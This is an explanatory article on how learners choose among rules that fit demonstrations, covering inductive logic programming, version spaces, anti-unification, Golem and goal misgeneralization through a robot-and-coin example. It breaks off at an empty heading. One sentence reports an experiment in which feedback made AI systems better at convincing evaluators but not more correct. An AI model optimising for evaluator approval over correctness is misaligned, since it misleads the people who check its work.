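# Which Rule a Learner Extracts from Demonstrations: Lessons from Symbolic Program Induction

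## Many rules fit the same demonstrations

In learning from demonstrations, a machine learning program receives recordings of someone doing a task and has to produce a general rule for doing it. Many rules fit the finite set of recordings but differ in situations that nobody recorded. Whatever makes a learner choose one fitting rule over another is called its inductive bias. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture, training procedure and data, and researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour. The bias is easier to see in symbolic program induction, the search for rules written in a formal language, because researchers can write down the candidate rules, order them and test them one at a time. Much of the theory comes from inductive logic programming (ILP), a field Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, in which the rules are logic programs.

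### A robot and a coin

Suppose a person is teaching a robot which object to take from a table. Each demonstration records a row of objects and which one the person took. In one scene, the person takes a yellow coin from the right-hand end and leaves a grey stone and a blue key. In every scene, the object taken is a coin, is yellow and is the rightmost, and no object left behind has any of these features. The person wants the coins, but the recordings don't include that information. Coin, yellow and rightmost are confounded features, which means that they always occur together in the demonstrations.

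Seven rules of the form "take an object if it has these features" reproduce every choice. Each rule can then be applied to a yellow coin at the left-hand end of the table and a grey stone at the right-hand end.

| Rule | What the robot takes |
|---|---|
| `pick(X) :- coin(X).` | the coin |
| `pick(X) :- yellow(X).` | the coin |
| `pick(X) :- rightmost(X).` | the stone |
| `pick(X) :- coin(X), yellow(X).` | the coin |
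| `pick(X) :- coin(X), rightmost(X).` | nothing |
| `pick(X) :- yellow(X), rightmost(X).` | nothing |
| `pick(X) :- coin(X), yellow(X), rightmost(X).` | nothing |

With *k* confounded features, 2^*k* − 1 rules fit the demonstrations. Each feature is either in the rule or out of it, which gives 2^*k* combinations, but the one with no features is excluded because it would make the robot take everything, including the objects that the person left. Ten confounded features give 1,023 rules. Conditions such as "not yellow" add no rules that fit, because every object taken has all the features. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help either, because the same seven rules still fit after a thousand scenes with a yellow coin on the right.

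The table lists "nothing" where a rule covers no object, but a real robot needs some default for that case. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that learns logical rules for grid games from one to five demonstrations. Its policies act at random when the learned rule permits no action. With that default, the three most cautious-looking combinations in the table would sometimes pick up the stone.

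### Reading a rule and stating the problem

The notation comes from logic programming, which *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) introduces for newcomers. The part before `:-` is the head and the part after it is the body. The `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any object. So `pick(X) :- coin(X), yellow(X).` means that, for every X, the robot picks X if X is a coin and X is yellow. Each condition in the body is called a literal.

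Background knowledge *B* holds what the learner has before it sees any choices. For a scene with the coin *a* and the stone *b* it might contain these facts:

`coin(a). yellow(a). rightmost(a). stone(b). grey(b).`

ILP systems usually assume that anything that does not follow from the stated facts is false (the closed-world assumption), so nobody needs to record that *b* is not a coin.

A set of statements entails another statement if every interpretation that makes the whole set true also makes that statement true. For rules this simple, the check is mechanical. Replacing X with *a* in the coin rule turns the body into `coin(a)`, which is in *B*, so *B* and the rule together entail `pick(a)`. Replacing X with *b* gives `coin(b)`, which is not in *B*, so they do not entail `pick(b)`.

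The ILP problem can now be stated exactly. Its input, in the notation of Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, is a triple (*E*, *B*, *H*). *E* contains positive examples *E*⁺, such as `pick(a)`, and negative examples *E*⁻, such as `pick(b)`. *H* is the hypothesis space, the set of all rules or sets of rules that the learner may consider. The task is to find a hypothesis *h* in *H* such that

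- *B* ∪ *h* ⊨ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁺, and
- *B* ∪ *h* ⊭ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁻,

where ⊨ means "entails". Cropper and Dumančić call a hypothesis complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second. In work on version spaces, "consistent" covers both, and a consistent rule is then one that reproduces every demonstration and covers no counterexample. An older statement of the problem, by Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, adds a condition on the input: the background knowledge must not already entail all the positive examples, or there would be nothing to learn.

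The objects left on the table are negative examples here. Silver and colleagues likewise treat every action the demonstrator could have taken but didn't as a negative example. They call these examples only approximately negative, because an action the demonstrator passed over may have been just as good.

The problem statement does not guarantee that only one rule will fit the examples. Cropper and Dumančić work through a case where only one does. Alice, who builds lego for a living and enjoys it, is happy. Bob builds lego but does not enjoy it, Claire enjoys it but is an estate agent, and Dave is an estate agent who does not enjoy it. All three are unhappy. Of six candidate rules for happiness, only "builds lego and enjoys lego" fits all four people. Bob's case rules out "builds lego" alone, and Claire's rules out "enjoys lego" alone. The robot's table has no comparable examples, since no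 object on it has one of the features but not the others.

Muggleton and De Raedt give a case closer to the robot's. An expedition reports that a creature named Tweety has wings and a beak. The background knowledge includes the rules that birds have wings and beaks and that vultures are birds. Given these rules, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a vulture" both entail the report. An ornithologist would find the vulture hypothesis rash, but the preference for "bird" has to come from something other than the evidence.

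### Why a learner needs a bias

The version space is the set of all expressible rules consistent with the examples so far. If the robot can express only conjunctions (conditions joined by "and") of the three features, its version space is the seven rules in the table.

Suppose the robot could express any rule based on the three features. An object either has or lacks each feature, so there are eight kinds of object. A rule can assign "take" or "leave" to each kind independently, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The demonstrations show only that the robot should take objects with all three features and leave objects with none. The other six kinds remain open, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the demonstrations.

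No demonstration contained a yellow coin that is not rightmost, which is one of the open kinds. Changing a rule's answer for this kind alone does not affect how well the rule fits the demonstrations. The 64 fitting rules therefore form pairs that differ only in their answer for this coin, so 32 rules take it and 32 leave it. The same holds for each of the other open kinds, and it would hold for any number of features. A learner that treats all fitting rules alike has no basis for choosing an answer in any case it has not seen.

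*The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, concludes that a learner cannot generalize without a bias by comparing the two ends of the version space. If every Boolean function is available, the most general consistent rule accepts everything except the negative examples already seen, while the most specific accepts only the positive examples already seen. The two rules therefore disagree about every new case. Since any learner that generalizes must have a bias, the useful question is what that bias favours.

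In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined bias as any reason for choosing one generalization over another apart from agreement with the data, a definition Gordon and desJardins quote. The textbook distinguishes language bias, which restricts the rules a learner can express, from preference bias, which ranks those rules. Decision-tree learning, for example, can represent any Boolean function but prefers smaller trees.

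A language bias alone is sometimes enough to decide unseen cases. In the textbook's example, a program predicts which articles a user will read. It has seen 5 of the 16 possible combinations of article features and may only use conjunctions, which already determines the answer for some of the unseen combinations. For the robot, the same restriction cuts 64 rules to seven but decides none of the six open kinds. For example, the robot takes the yellow coin on the left under three of the seven rules and leaves it under the other four. A narrower language would decide this case. Without the word `rightmost`, only three rules remain, and the robot takes the coin under all of them. But if the person did mean the rightmost object, a learner without the word cannot express the rule. Once a demonstration shows that a rightmost stone is the one to take, no expressible rule fits and the version space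 is empty.

A preference bias carries less risk of this kind, because the rules it ranks low stay available. It can favour short rules, a preference formalized by the minimum description length principle, or the most specific rule that covers the examples, called the least general generalization. On the robot's table, these two preferences lead to different behaviour. The most specific of the seven rules has all three conditions and leaves the left-hand coin where it is. The shortest rules have one condition each and include both the intended rule and the one that takes the stone.

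### From rules to imitation

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other embodied systems, defines imitation learning as training a policy from reference behaviour. A policy is whatever maps situations to actions. The plainest method is behaviour cloning, which treats the demonstrations as ordinary supervised training data and minimises

−Σ log π(*a* | *h*, *g*),

where π is the policy, *a* the demonstrated action, *h* the history of observations and *g* the task description. The sum is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. In each recorded scene all seven of the robot's rules single out exactly the object that the person took. Read as policies, they give that action probability 1, and since log 1 = 0 their loss is zero. Minimising the loss further is impossible, and the loss does not distinguish the coin rule from the rightmost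 rule.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that imitators with access to more information sometimes performed worse, because behaviour cloning ignores what caused the expert's action. The robot example shows a similar problem on a small scale. Without position among its observations, the robot has three candidate rules. Adding position creates four more, none of which takes the coin on the left.

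A robot that has learned the rightmost rule reaches past the coin and picks up the stone without fumbling. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes such failures as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that gave good results in training but gives bad ones in new situations. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if, in the new situation, the system still has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The paper provisionally counts a system as capable if a small amount of tuning would get it to do the task. The robot is capable in this sense, since replacing `rightmost` with `coin` repairs it. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

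A loss of capability looks different from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert it could follow. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully and was penalized repeatedly. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization. Of the four rules without a lone condition, "coin and yellow" succeeds on the robot's table, while the other three leave the robot idle or acting at random. Those three rules also fail, but as with the flipped view, the behaviour gives little basis for attributing a goal.

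Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrong specification, in which the designers reward or demonstrate something other than what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. The feedback was at fault in that experiment, whereas every choice recorded from the robot's teacher was right. The best-known case with a trained neural network has the same structure as the robot's. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that had always found the coin at the end of the level ran past it once researchers had moved it.

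Neural networks are not essential to the problem, as a small example from Shah and colleagues makes clear. An assistant learns a traveller's taste in flights from two past bookings. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, with weights *c*, *s* and *n*. The bookings imply four inequalities, which reduce to

3*c* ≥ *s*,  *n* ≥ *c* + *s*,  *c* + *n* ≥ *s*.

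The traveller's true weights, (−1, −5, −3), fit both bookings. She dislikes cost, stops and night flights, and stops most of all. The weights (1, −5, 2) also fit, although they describe somebody who enjoys paying more and flying at night. The strong aversion to stops is enough to explain both bookings, so they don't determine even the sign of the other two weights. An assistant with the second set of weights then books the worst flight on offer.

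Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of the 32-against-32 argument that applies to goals rather than rules. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under all training conditions. If the two objectives differ greatly under some new condition, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may return one that pursues the wrong objective under the new condition. Like the 32-against-32 argument, their lemma shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, because it assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the capable agents over the others.

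Training methods favour some of the rules that fit the data over others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used reward to train agents to reach an object of one fixed colour and shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects with other combinations of colour and shape. The reward had never separated colour from shape, yet shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The agents learned from reward rather than demonstrations, so the result does not transfer directly to imitation. It does show that a network can have a preference bias, which the experimenters could discover only by running the agents on hundreds of test pairs.

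### What symbolic learners make visible

With a symbolic learner, much of that investigation is unnecessary because researchers can list all the candidate rules before any test. However, hypothesis spaces grow quickly and fill up with duplicates, such as rules that differ only in variable names. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo prove that recognising such duplicates is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling. A faster method that removes only some of the duplicates still cut one solving time from over an hour to 17 seconds.

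A readable rule can also let people predict a failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports on SYMPOL, which trains a small decision tree as a policy. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Researchers could see from the tree that the policy would not handle a change in this layout, and the agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. The work classifies this as goal misgeneralization, although by Shah and colleagues' test, an agent that gets stuck may only have lost a capability.

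Some symbolic systems also guarantee an optimal hypothesis, meaning that no other hypothesis in *H* has a lower value under a given cost function. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes how Popper, an ILP system, searches for an optimal hypothesis, in this case the smallest one that entails all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Popper uses a solver to find a hypothesis of a given size, tests it on the examples, and turns the result into constraints that rule out further candidates. It increases the size when no candidates of the current size remain. If such a system returns a spurious rule, that rule is still optimal under the stated cost function, so a better search would not fix the problem. On the robot's table, `coin`, `yellow` and `rightmost` each give a rule of two literals, counting the head. All three are optimal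 under a cost function that counts only literals, so it cannot break the tie.

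## Anti-unification and the least general rule

Counting literals leaves the robot's learner with three equally good rules. Preferring the most specific rule leaves only one, which a short procedure can find without searching through the candidates. The procedure, anti-unification, takes two or more expressions and computes an expression that has all of them as instances. Gordon Plotkin and John Reynolds each published an algorithm for it in 1970.

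### Comparing two expressions

The simplest version works on terms. A term is a constant such as *a*, a variable such as *x*, or a function symbol applied to other terms, as in g(a, b). One term is an instance of another if replacing the other's variables produces it, with the same replacement wherever a variable occurs. Cerna and Kutsia, in *Anti-unification and Generalization*, a survey of the field, illustrate the algorithm with the terms f(a, g(a, b)) and f(c, g(c, d)). It goes through both terms in parallel and keeps a list of the mismatches it has met:

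1. Both terms begin with f and have two arguments, so f stays. This leaves *a* to compare with *c*, and g(a, b) with g(c, d).
2. The constants *a* and *c* differ. The algorithm writes a new variable *x* in this place and records that *x* stands for the pair (a, c).
3. Both second arguments begin with g, so g stays. This leaves *a* to compare with *c*, and *b* with *d*.
4. The pair (a, c) is already on the list, so the algorithm writes *x* again.
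5. The pair (b, d) is new and gets a new variable, *y*.

The result is f(x, g(x, y)). Replacing *x* with *a* and *y* with *b* gives back the first term, and replacing them with *c* and *d* gives back the second.

Step 4 is the important one because the first two constants in each input are the same, and reusing *x* preserves that match in the result. The term f(x, g(y, z)) also has both inputs as instances, but it covers terms such as f(a, g(b, d)), where the first two constants differ.

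In 1976 Gérard Huet wrote the algorithm as a recursive function, which Ayala-Rincón, Dias Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Unification Completeness Analysis in PVS*, restate:

λ(s, t) = f(λ(s₁, t₁), …, λ(sₘ, tₘ)) if s = f(s₁, …, sₘ) and t = f(t₁, …, tₘ),

λ(s, t) = φ(s, t) otherwise,

where φ gives every pair of terms its own variable.

This form makes it easy to prove that no common generalization is more specific. Let *r* be any term that has both *s* and *t* as instances. Each variable *v* in *r* then stands for some term v₁ in *s* and some term v₂ in *t*. Replacing each *v* in *r* with λ(v₁, v₂) gives λ(s, t), because *s* and *t* both have *r*'s function symbols in the same places, and the algorithm keeps those symbols until it reaches the places where *r* has variables. So λ(s, t) is an instance of *r*. The argument works only if λ always returns the same result for the same pair,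 which step 4 ensures. λ(s, t) is therefore the least general generalization (lgg), and it is unique except for the names of the variables. For three or more terms, the algorithm generalizes the first two, then generalizes the result with the third, and so on.

Ayala-Rincón and colleagues have checked by computer that the algorithm always finds this least general answer. An earlier computer-checked proof showed that the answer always generalizes both inputs. In that proof, 91% of the effort went into two cases that look trivial on paper, identical symbols and repeated mismatches. Ayala-Rincón and colleagues also note that unification, the search for a common instance of two terms, fails when two function symbols clash, whereas anti-unification writes a variable and continues, so it always returns an answer.

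Anti-unification uses the same variable wherever the same pair of differing terms recurs, even if the match is accidental. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) applies it to the conditions "x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1" and "x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2", treating *x* and *y* as constants. The result is "x ≤ h and y ≤ h", with one variable *h* for both limits. This is correct if the same setting determines both limits. If they matched by chance, the learner needs another example, such as "x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2", before it gives them separate variables.

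### From terms to rules

A rule can become more general when a variable replaces a constant or when a condition disappears. Subsumption, the ordering that Plotkin used, allows both. A rule *C* subsumes a rule *D* if some replacement of *C*'s variables turns its literals into a subset of *D*'s literals. To find the lgg of two rules, the algorithm pairs every literal of one with every literal of the other that has the same predicate and is on the same side of the `:-`. It anti-unifies each pair, using one list of mismatches for all pairs, and collects the results.

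Plotkin (1970), in *A Note on Inductive Generalization*, starts from two observations about heated iron, which look like this in the notation used here:

`melted(bit1) :- iron(bit1), heated(bit1, 419).`

`melted(bit2) :- iron(bit2), heated(bit2, 419).`

Their lgg is `melted(X) :- iron(X), heated(X, 419).` The two pieces of iron become X in all three places, but 419 stays because both observations contain it. The rule doesn't cover iron at 420 °C. (The figure is Plotkin's; real iron melts at about 1,538 °C.)

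His second example is a game on a board with two squares. The first player has won in two positions, one with a cross on the left and a nought on the right, the other with crosses on both squares. Each position has two conditions, so there are four pairs to anti-unify. Two of the four results are redundant, which leaves

`win(P) :- occupied(left, cross, P), occupied(right, M, P).`

The rule is that a position is a win if it has a cross on the left and any mark on the right. It requires a mark on the right only because neither example had an empty right-hand square. Plotkin calls the rule "fairly reasonable" given the evidence.

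The resulting rule can be impractically long. Each of its literals comes from choosing one literal from each input rule, so *n* rules with *m* literals each can give up to *m*ⁿ literals. In Plotkin's example, two rules with nine literals each and a single predicate give a raw result of at least 81 literals. Five such rules could give 59,049. Many of these literals are redundant, but to remove one, the program must test whether a very long rule subsumes another that is only one literal shorter. Plotkin considered this the method's main computational weakness.

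For the robot, each demonstration becomes a rule with the person's choice as its head and the facts of the scene as its body. Two scenes with a coin and a stone give

`pick(a) :- coin(a), yellow(a), rightmost(a), stone(b), grey(b).`

`pick(c) :- coin(c), yellow(c), rightmost(c), stone(d), grey(d).`

and their lgg is

`pick(X) :- coin(X), yellow(X), rightmost(X), stone(Y), grey(Y).`

Under this rule, the robot takes a yellow coin from the right-hand end only if there is also a grey stone on the table. A third scene with a blue key in place of the stone removes the last two conditions, because nothing in that scene matches `stone` or `grey`. The remaining rule is the longest of the seven candidates, and under it the robot does nothing when the coin lies on the left.

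### Background knowledge and Golem

So far the learner has compared only what each example's own description contains. Plotkin also defined a relative least general generalization (rlgg), which takes background knowledge into account. Nicoletti and Monard, in *Learning Horn Clauses using the ILP System GOLEM*, state it for two examples e₁ and e₂ and a conjunction *K* of known facts:

rlgg(e₁, e₂) = lgg(e₁ ← K, e₂ ← K).

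Both examples get the whole of *K* as their body, and the lgg picks out what the two have in common. Nicoletti and Monard work through a case with two pictures. In the first, a rectangle sits on a square, and the square is to the left of a triangle. In the second, a rectangle sits on a triangle, and there is a square to the left of the triangle. Ten facts describe the two pictures, so each rule has 11 literals and there are 121 pairs, of which 21 have matching predicates. Without the redundant literals and the facts that hold anyway, the result is

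`scene(X) :- on(X,Y,Z), rectangle(Y), left_of(X,M,N), square(M), triangle(N).`

In words, a rectangle sits on something, and a square is to the left of a triangle. The shape of the rectangle's support, Z, is left unspecified because Z was a square in one picture and a triangle in the other.

Golem, which Muggleton and Feng presented in *Efficient Induction of Logic Programs* (1990), was built around this operation. Cropper and Dumančić class it as a bottom-up system, meaning that it generalizes from the examples instead of starting with a general rule and adding conditions. Its main difficulty was again the size of the rlgg, which can have up to (n + 1)ᵐ literals for *n* background facts and *m* examples, as Muggleton noted in *Inverse Entailment and Progol* (1995). Twenty facts and five examples allow about four million literals. If the background knowledge contains arbitrary rules as well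 as facts, there may be no finite rlgg.

Golem avoids both problems by narrowing its language. It first converts background rules into a finite list of facts, then admits a new variable only if the earlier variables leave it exactly one possible value. *Towards a system based on asymmetric relative minimal generalisation* (Muggleton, Santos and Tamaddoni-Nezhad) shows the drawback on a standard test problem, in which the learner has to find out which trains travel east. The intended rule is that the train has a car that is both short and closed. A train has several cars, so "the train has car B" does not determine B, and Golem cannot use that condition. It can only go from each car to the next. From two eastbound trains it produces a rule with 16 conditions. One requires the first car to carry a single triangle, and two others require the third car to be closed and short. The rule includes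 the intended property but ties it to the third car and adds more than a dozen conditions that just happen to hold for both trains.

The finished system makes its rules more general than this. As Nicoletti and Monard describe it, Golem draws a random sample of pairs of positive examples (eight by default), computes the rlgg of each pair and discards any that cover a negative example. It selects the one that covers the most positive examples and keeps adding examples to it as long as the coverage grows. *Schema Independent Relational Learning* (2015) calls this stage greedy. Finally, Golem removes conditions that the rule does not need in order to exclude the negative examples.

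On the robot's table, any one of the three conditions is enough to exclude the objects left behind, so that last reduction step removes the other two. Which condition stays depends on the order in which the learner tries removing them. Even a learner that starts from the most specific rule can therefore end up with `rightmost` alone and take the stone.

### How coincidences disappear

Without that final step, further demonstrations can make the lgg more general but never more specific. A condition stays as long as it has held in every demonstration. Suppose that an irrelevant feature holds in any one demonstration with probability *p*, independently of the other demonstrations. It holds in all of *n* demonstrations with probability *p*ⁿ, so out of *m* such features, *m* · *p*ⁿ survive on average. For 100 irrelevant features, the formula gives these figures:

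| Probability *p* | Left after 5 demonstrations | After 10 | After 50 | Demonstrations until the average is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 | almost 0 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 35 | 0.5 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 90 | 61 | 459 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | never |

The number of features matters much less than *p*. At *p* = 0.5, multiplying the number of features by a thousand adds only about ten demonstrations. If the features are independent of one another, the chance that none of the 100 remains is about 4% after five demonstrations and 91% after ten.

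Accidental matches between values count as features too. A description with 15 places, each holding one of ten equally likely values, has 105 pairs of places that could match by chance. With two demonstrations, on average about one pair matches by chance in both. With three, the average number of pairs that match in all of them falls to about 0.1.

Muggleton and colleagues measured something similar on four drug-design datasets. Their method starts with the longest rule that describes one example, then drops the conditions that prevent it from covering a second, a third, and so on. The rule therefore never grows, but the result depends on which example comes first. As the number of examples increased from one to five, the rules generally shortened exponentially, at rates that differed between datasets, and covered a larger share of the positive examples. The formula *m* · *p*ⁿ predicts an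 exponential fall when the features have similar values of *p*. When the values differ, features with low *p* disappear first, and the remaining conditions are increasingly those that almost always hold.

The assumption that demonstrations are independent is often doubtful. If someone records ten demonstrations in one kitchen on one afternoon, the lighting and the table are the same in all ten, so the recordings provide no more evidence about features like these than one would.

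A common but irrelevant feature does little harm while its frequency stays the same. With *p* = 0.99, it has a 90% chance of remaining in the rule after ten demonstrations, but it then blocks the rule in only one new situation out of 100. It does more harm if its frequency later falls. For the robot, `rightmost` had *p* = 1 in training. If the coins are always on the left after training, its frequency drops to zero and the rule never applies.

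### When there is no single best answer

The lgg is unique for ordinary terms, and for clauses ordered by subsumption. It often stops being unique once the learner knows that differently written expressions can mean the same thing. For such cases, Cerna and Kutsia look for a set of common generalizations that is complete and minimal. Complete means that for every common generalization, the set contains one at least as specific. Minimal means that no member is more specific than another. They distinguish four types of problem by the size of this set:

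- **Unitary:** the set always has exactly one member.
- **Finitary:** the set is always finite but sometimes has several members.
- **Infinitary:** the set always exists, but for some inputs it is infinite.
- **Nullary:** for some inputs there is no such set.

Their finitary example uses a function f that is associative and commutative, so that neither the grouping nor the order of its arguments matters. The terms are f(f(a, a), b) and f(f(b, b), a). If *a* is an apple and *b* a banana, the first is a bag with two apples and a banana, and the second a bag with two bananas and an apple. There are two best generalizations:

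f(f(x, x), y) and f(f(x, a), b).

One rule describes a bag with two fruits of the same kind and a third of any kind. The other rule describes a bag with an apple, a banana and one more fruit. A bag with two cherries and a pear fits only the first, and a bag with an apple, a banana and a cherry fits only the second. Neither rule is more specific than the other, so "choose the most specific rule" does not determine which one to learn.

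Anti-unification can be infinitary when h(t, t) = t for every term t. The terms h(a, b) and h(b, a) then have the common generalization h(h(x, b), h(a, y)). Setting x to a and y to b gives h(h(a, b), h(a, b)), which equals h(a, b), while setting x to b and y to a gives h(h(b, b), h(a, a)), which equals h(b, a). Swapping the inner constants gives another common generalization, h(h(x, a), h(b, y)). Applying h to two different generalizations produces a new one, and Cerna and Kutsia show that repeating this step yields an infinite minimal set of generalizations.

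Their nullary example has two functions, each with its own neutral element, just as addition has 0 and multiplication has 1. Every complete set of generalizations of the two neutral elements contains one member strictly more specific than another, so no complete set is minimal.

Small changes to the language can change a problem's type. *Nominal anti-unification* (2025) deals with expressions that contain bound names, like the *n* in "for every *n*". The problem is nullary in general but becomes unitary if the generalizations may use only a fixed, finite set of names.

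Restricting the allowed generalizations can also leave examples without a unique most specific one. In *Anti-unification in Constraint Logic Programming*, Yernaux and Vanhoof (2019) require different variables in a generalization to stand for different variables in each example. Their abstract example can be read as two scenes. In one, a cup is on a plate. In the other, there are a cup and a plate, and a third object is on a fourth. The scenes have two most specific generalizations, "there are a cup and a plate" and "something is on something else". Combining these would require four variables, two of which would have to stand for the cup in the first scene. Plotkin's ordering allows this and returns the combined generalization. Under the stricter requirement, finding the generalization with the most conditions is NP-complete, which means that no fast method for all cases is known. Yernaux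 and Vanhoof proved in *Anti-Unification of Unordered Goals* (2022) that minimizing the number of variables in a generalization is NP-hard even without that requirement.

A program that finds several best answers can return all of them or use a further criterion to pick one. *Higher-Order Equational Pattern Anti-Unification* (Cerna and Kutsia, 2018) presents a greedy version of its algorithm that picks one to save time. When an associative or commutative function allows several ways to match arguments, the greedy version scores the alternatives and follows only one. The scoring criterion is then part of the learner's preference bias. *Algebraic Anti-Unification* (Antić, 2024) extends the theory from terms to arbitrary algebras and works with sets of minimally general generalizations from the start. It leaves open which algebras always have a single best answer.

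### Subsumption and implication

"Least general" also depends on what counts as more general. Plotkin compared rules by subsumption because it was manageable. At the time, nobody knew whether a program could always decide if one clause implies another. Later work showed that no program can, even for Horn clauses, which make up ordinary logic programs. Subsumption is decidable, but it misses some implications because it compares two rules as written and ignores what follows from using a rule several times.

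Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf, in *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses*, give an example with two recursive rules, in which the same predicate appears in the head and the body:

`P(f(f(a))) :- P(a).`

`P(f(b)) :- P(b).`

Suppose f(x) is the rung above x on a ladder, and P(x) means that a robot can reach rung x. In the first example, the robot can get two rungs up from rung *a*. In the second, it can get one rung up from rung *b*. The natural generalization is `P(f(x)) :- P(x).`, which means that a robot that can reach one rung can also reach the next. Applying this rule twice gives the first example.

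Plotkin's algorithm returns something else. In the heads it keeps the outer f and is left with the pair (f(a), b). In the bodies it finds the pair (a, b). The pairs are different, so they get different variables, and the result is

`P(f(y)) :- P(x).`

According to this rule, a robot that can reach at least one rung can reach every rung that has another below it. Setting *y* equal to *x* gives the natural rule, so the "least general" rule is the more general of the two. The algorithm cannot return the natural rule, because no single replacement of *x* turns `P(f(x)) :- P(x).` into the first example.

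The problem also arises without function symbols. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf consider the rules `P(x,y,z) :- P(y,z,x).` and `P(x,y,z) :- P(z,x,y).`, which rotate the three arguments in opposite directions. Applying either rule twice has the same effect as applying the other once, so the rules are logically equivalent and either would serve as the generalization of both. But their lgg under subsumption is `P(x,y,z) :- P(u,v,w).`, under which P holds for every triple if it holds for any.

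Using implication as the ordering would avoid these errors, but a least generalization then does not always exist:

| Ordering | Horn clauses | All clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | always exists | always exists |
| Implication | may not exist | exists if at least one input is free of function symbols and not trivially true |
| Implication with background knowledge | may not exist | may not exist |

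The ladder shows how two examples can have no least general rule. If one example states that the robot can always climb two rungs and the other that it can always climb three, then both are implied by "it can always climb one rung" and also by "if it can reach any rung, it can reach every rung with at least two below it". Neither of these rules implies the other, and no Horn clause more specific than either one implies both examples. In his doctoral thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, Plotkin had already proved that two clauses always have an lgg when there is no background knowledge, and that his positive results extend only to some simple kinds of background knowledge.

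### When the narrowest rule is safe

For non-recursive rules like the robot's, the lgg covers only cases that the intended rule also covers, provided the intended rule is a single conjunction that the learner can express. The intended rule covers every demonstration, so it is one of their common generalizations, and the lgg is at least as specific as any of these. The robot may leave a coin on the table, but it will never take a stone. Muggleton describes the rlgg as the hypothesis with the fewest possible errors of commission, which are cases that the learned rule covers and the intended one does not. In the study of language learning, a similar preference for the narrowest fitting rule is called the subset principle.

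The guarantee fails if the intended rule is not a single conjunction. Suppose the person wants both coins and keys, and the two demonstrations show a yellow coin and a yellow key, each at the right-hand end. The lgg is `pick(X) :- yellow(X), rightmost(X).`, and the robot takes a yellow stone if one lies at that end. If the objects in the two demonstrations have nothing in common, the lgg is `pick(X).` and the robot takes everything. Anti-unification always returns a rule, so the user gets no warning when the rule is wrong.

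As a remedy, Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf mention dividing the examples into groups and computing a separate lgg for each. Golem does this by learning one rule, setting aside the examples it covers and starting again with the rest. The grouping is then another choice that the demonstrations don't determine. If every example has its own group, the learner has only memorized its data.

Anti-unification is also sensitive to mistakes in the demonstrations. If the person accidentally picks up a yellow stone from the right-hand end even once, the rule loses the condition `coin`. No later demonstration can restore it, because generalizing only removes conditions.

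Even where the guarantee holds, it only prevents the rule from covering cases it shouldn't. The rule may still miss many cases it should cover, and how much that matters depends on what the robot does when no rule applies. A robot that stops and waits for help loses some time, but one that acts at random may still take the stone.

In some tasks, doing nothing is the dangerous error. Suppose a person teaches a robot to clear broken glass from a playroom floor, and every piece in the demonstrations is green. The most specific rule is to remove green glass, so the robot leaves clear glass on the floor. A robot that must either remove or leave each object can't be cautious about both actions, because narrowing the rule for one broadens the rule for the other. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse, since the demonstrations don't show it. If the robot can ask, it can learn a narrow rule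 for each action. For example, if all the toys the person left on the floor were wooden, the rule for leaving things would cover only wooden things. Clear glass would then fall under neither rule, and the robot could ask what to do with it.

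## Learning from demonstrations without counterexamples

Demonstrations show what a person did but rarely what the person would refuse to do. The grey stone is a partial exception, because the person left it on the table. No recording shows what the person would do with a yellow coin on the left, because no coin was ever there. A robot that asks about clear glass gets information its recordings lack.

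Learning theorists study an extreme version of this gap, in which the learner sees only positive examples. They treat a rule as the set of cases it covers and give the learner members of that set one at a time. If the learner's guess is too narrow, it will eventually see a case that the guess excludes, but if the guess is too broad, every later example will fit it and the learner will never see evidence of the error.

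A learner without counterexamples can assume that its examples are complete, so that anything missing from them counts as negative. According to *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025), most earlier ILP systems that learn from positive examples alone do this. The assumption suits a finished list, such as the stations on a railway line. For the robot, it would mean that the person refuses every object they were not recorded taking, which leaves nothing to generalize.

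### Gold's theorem

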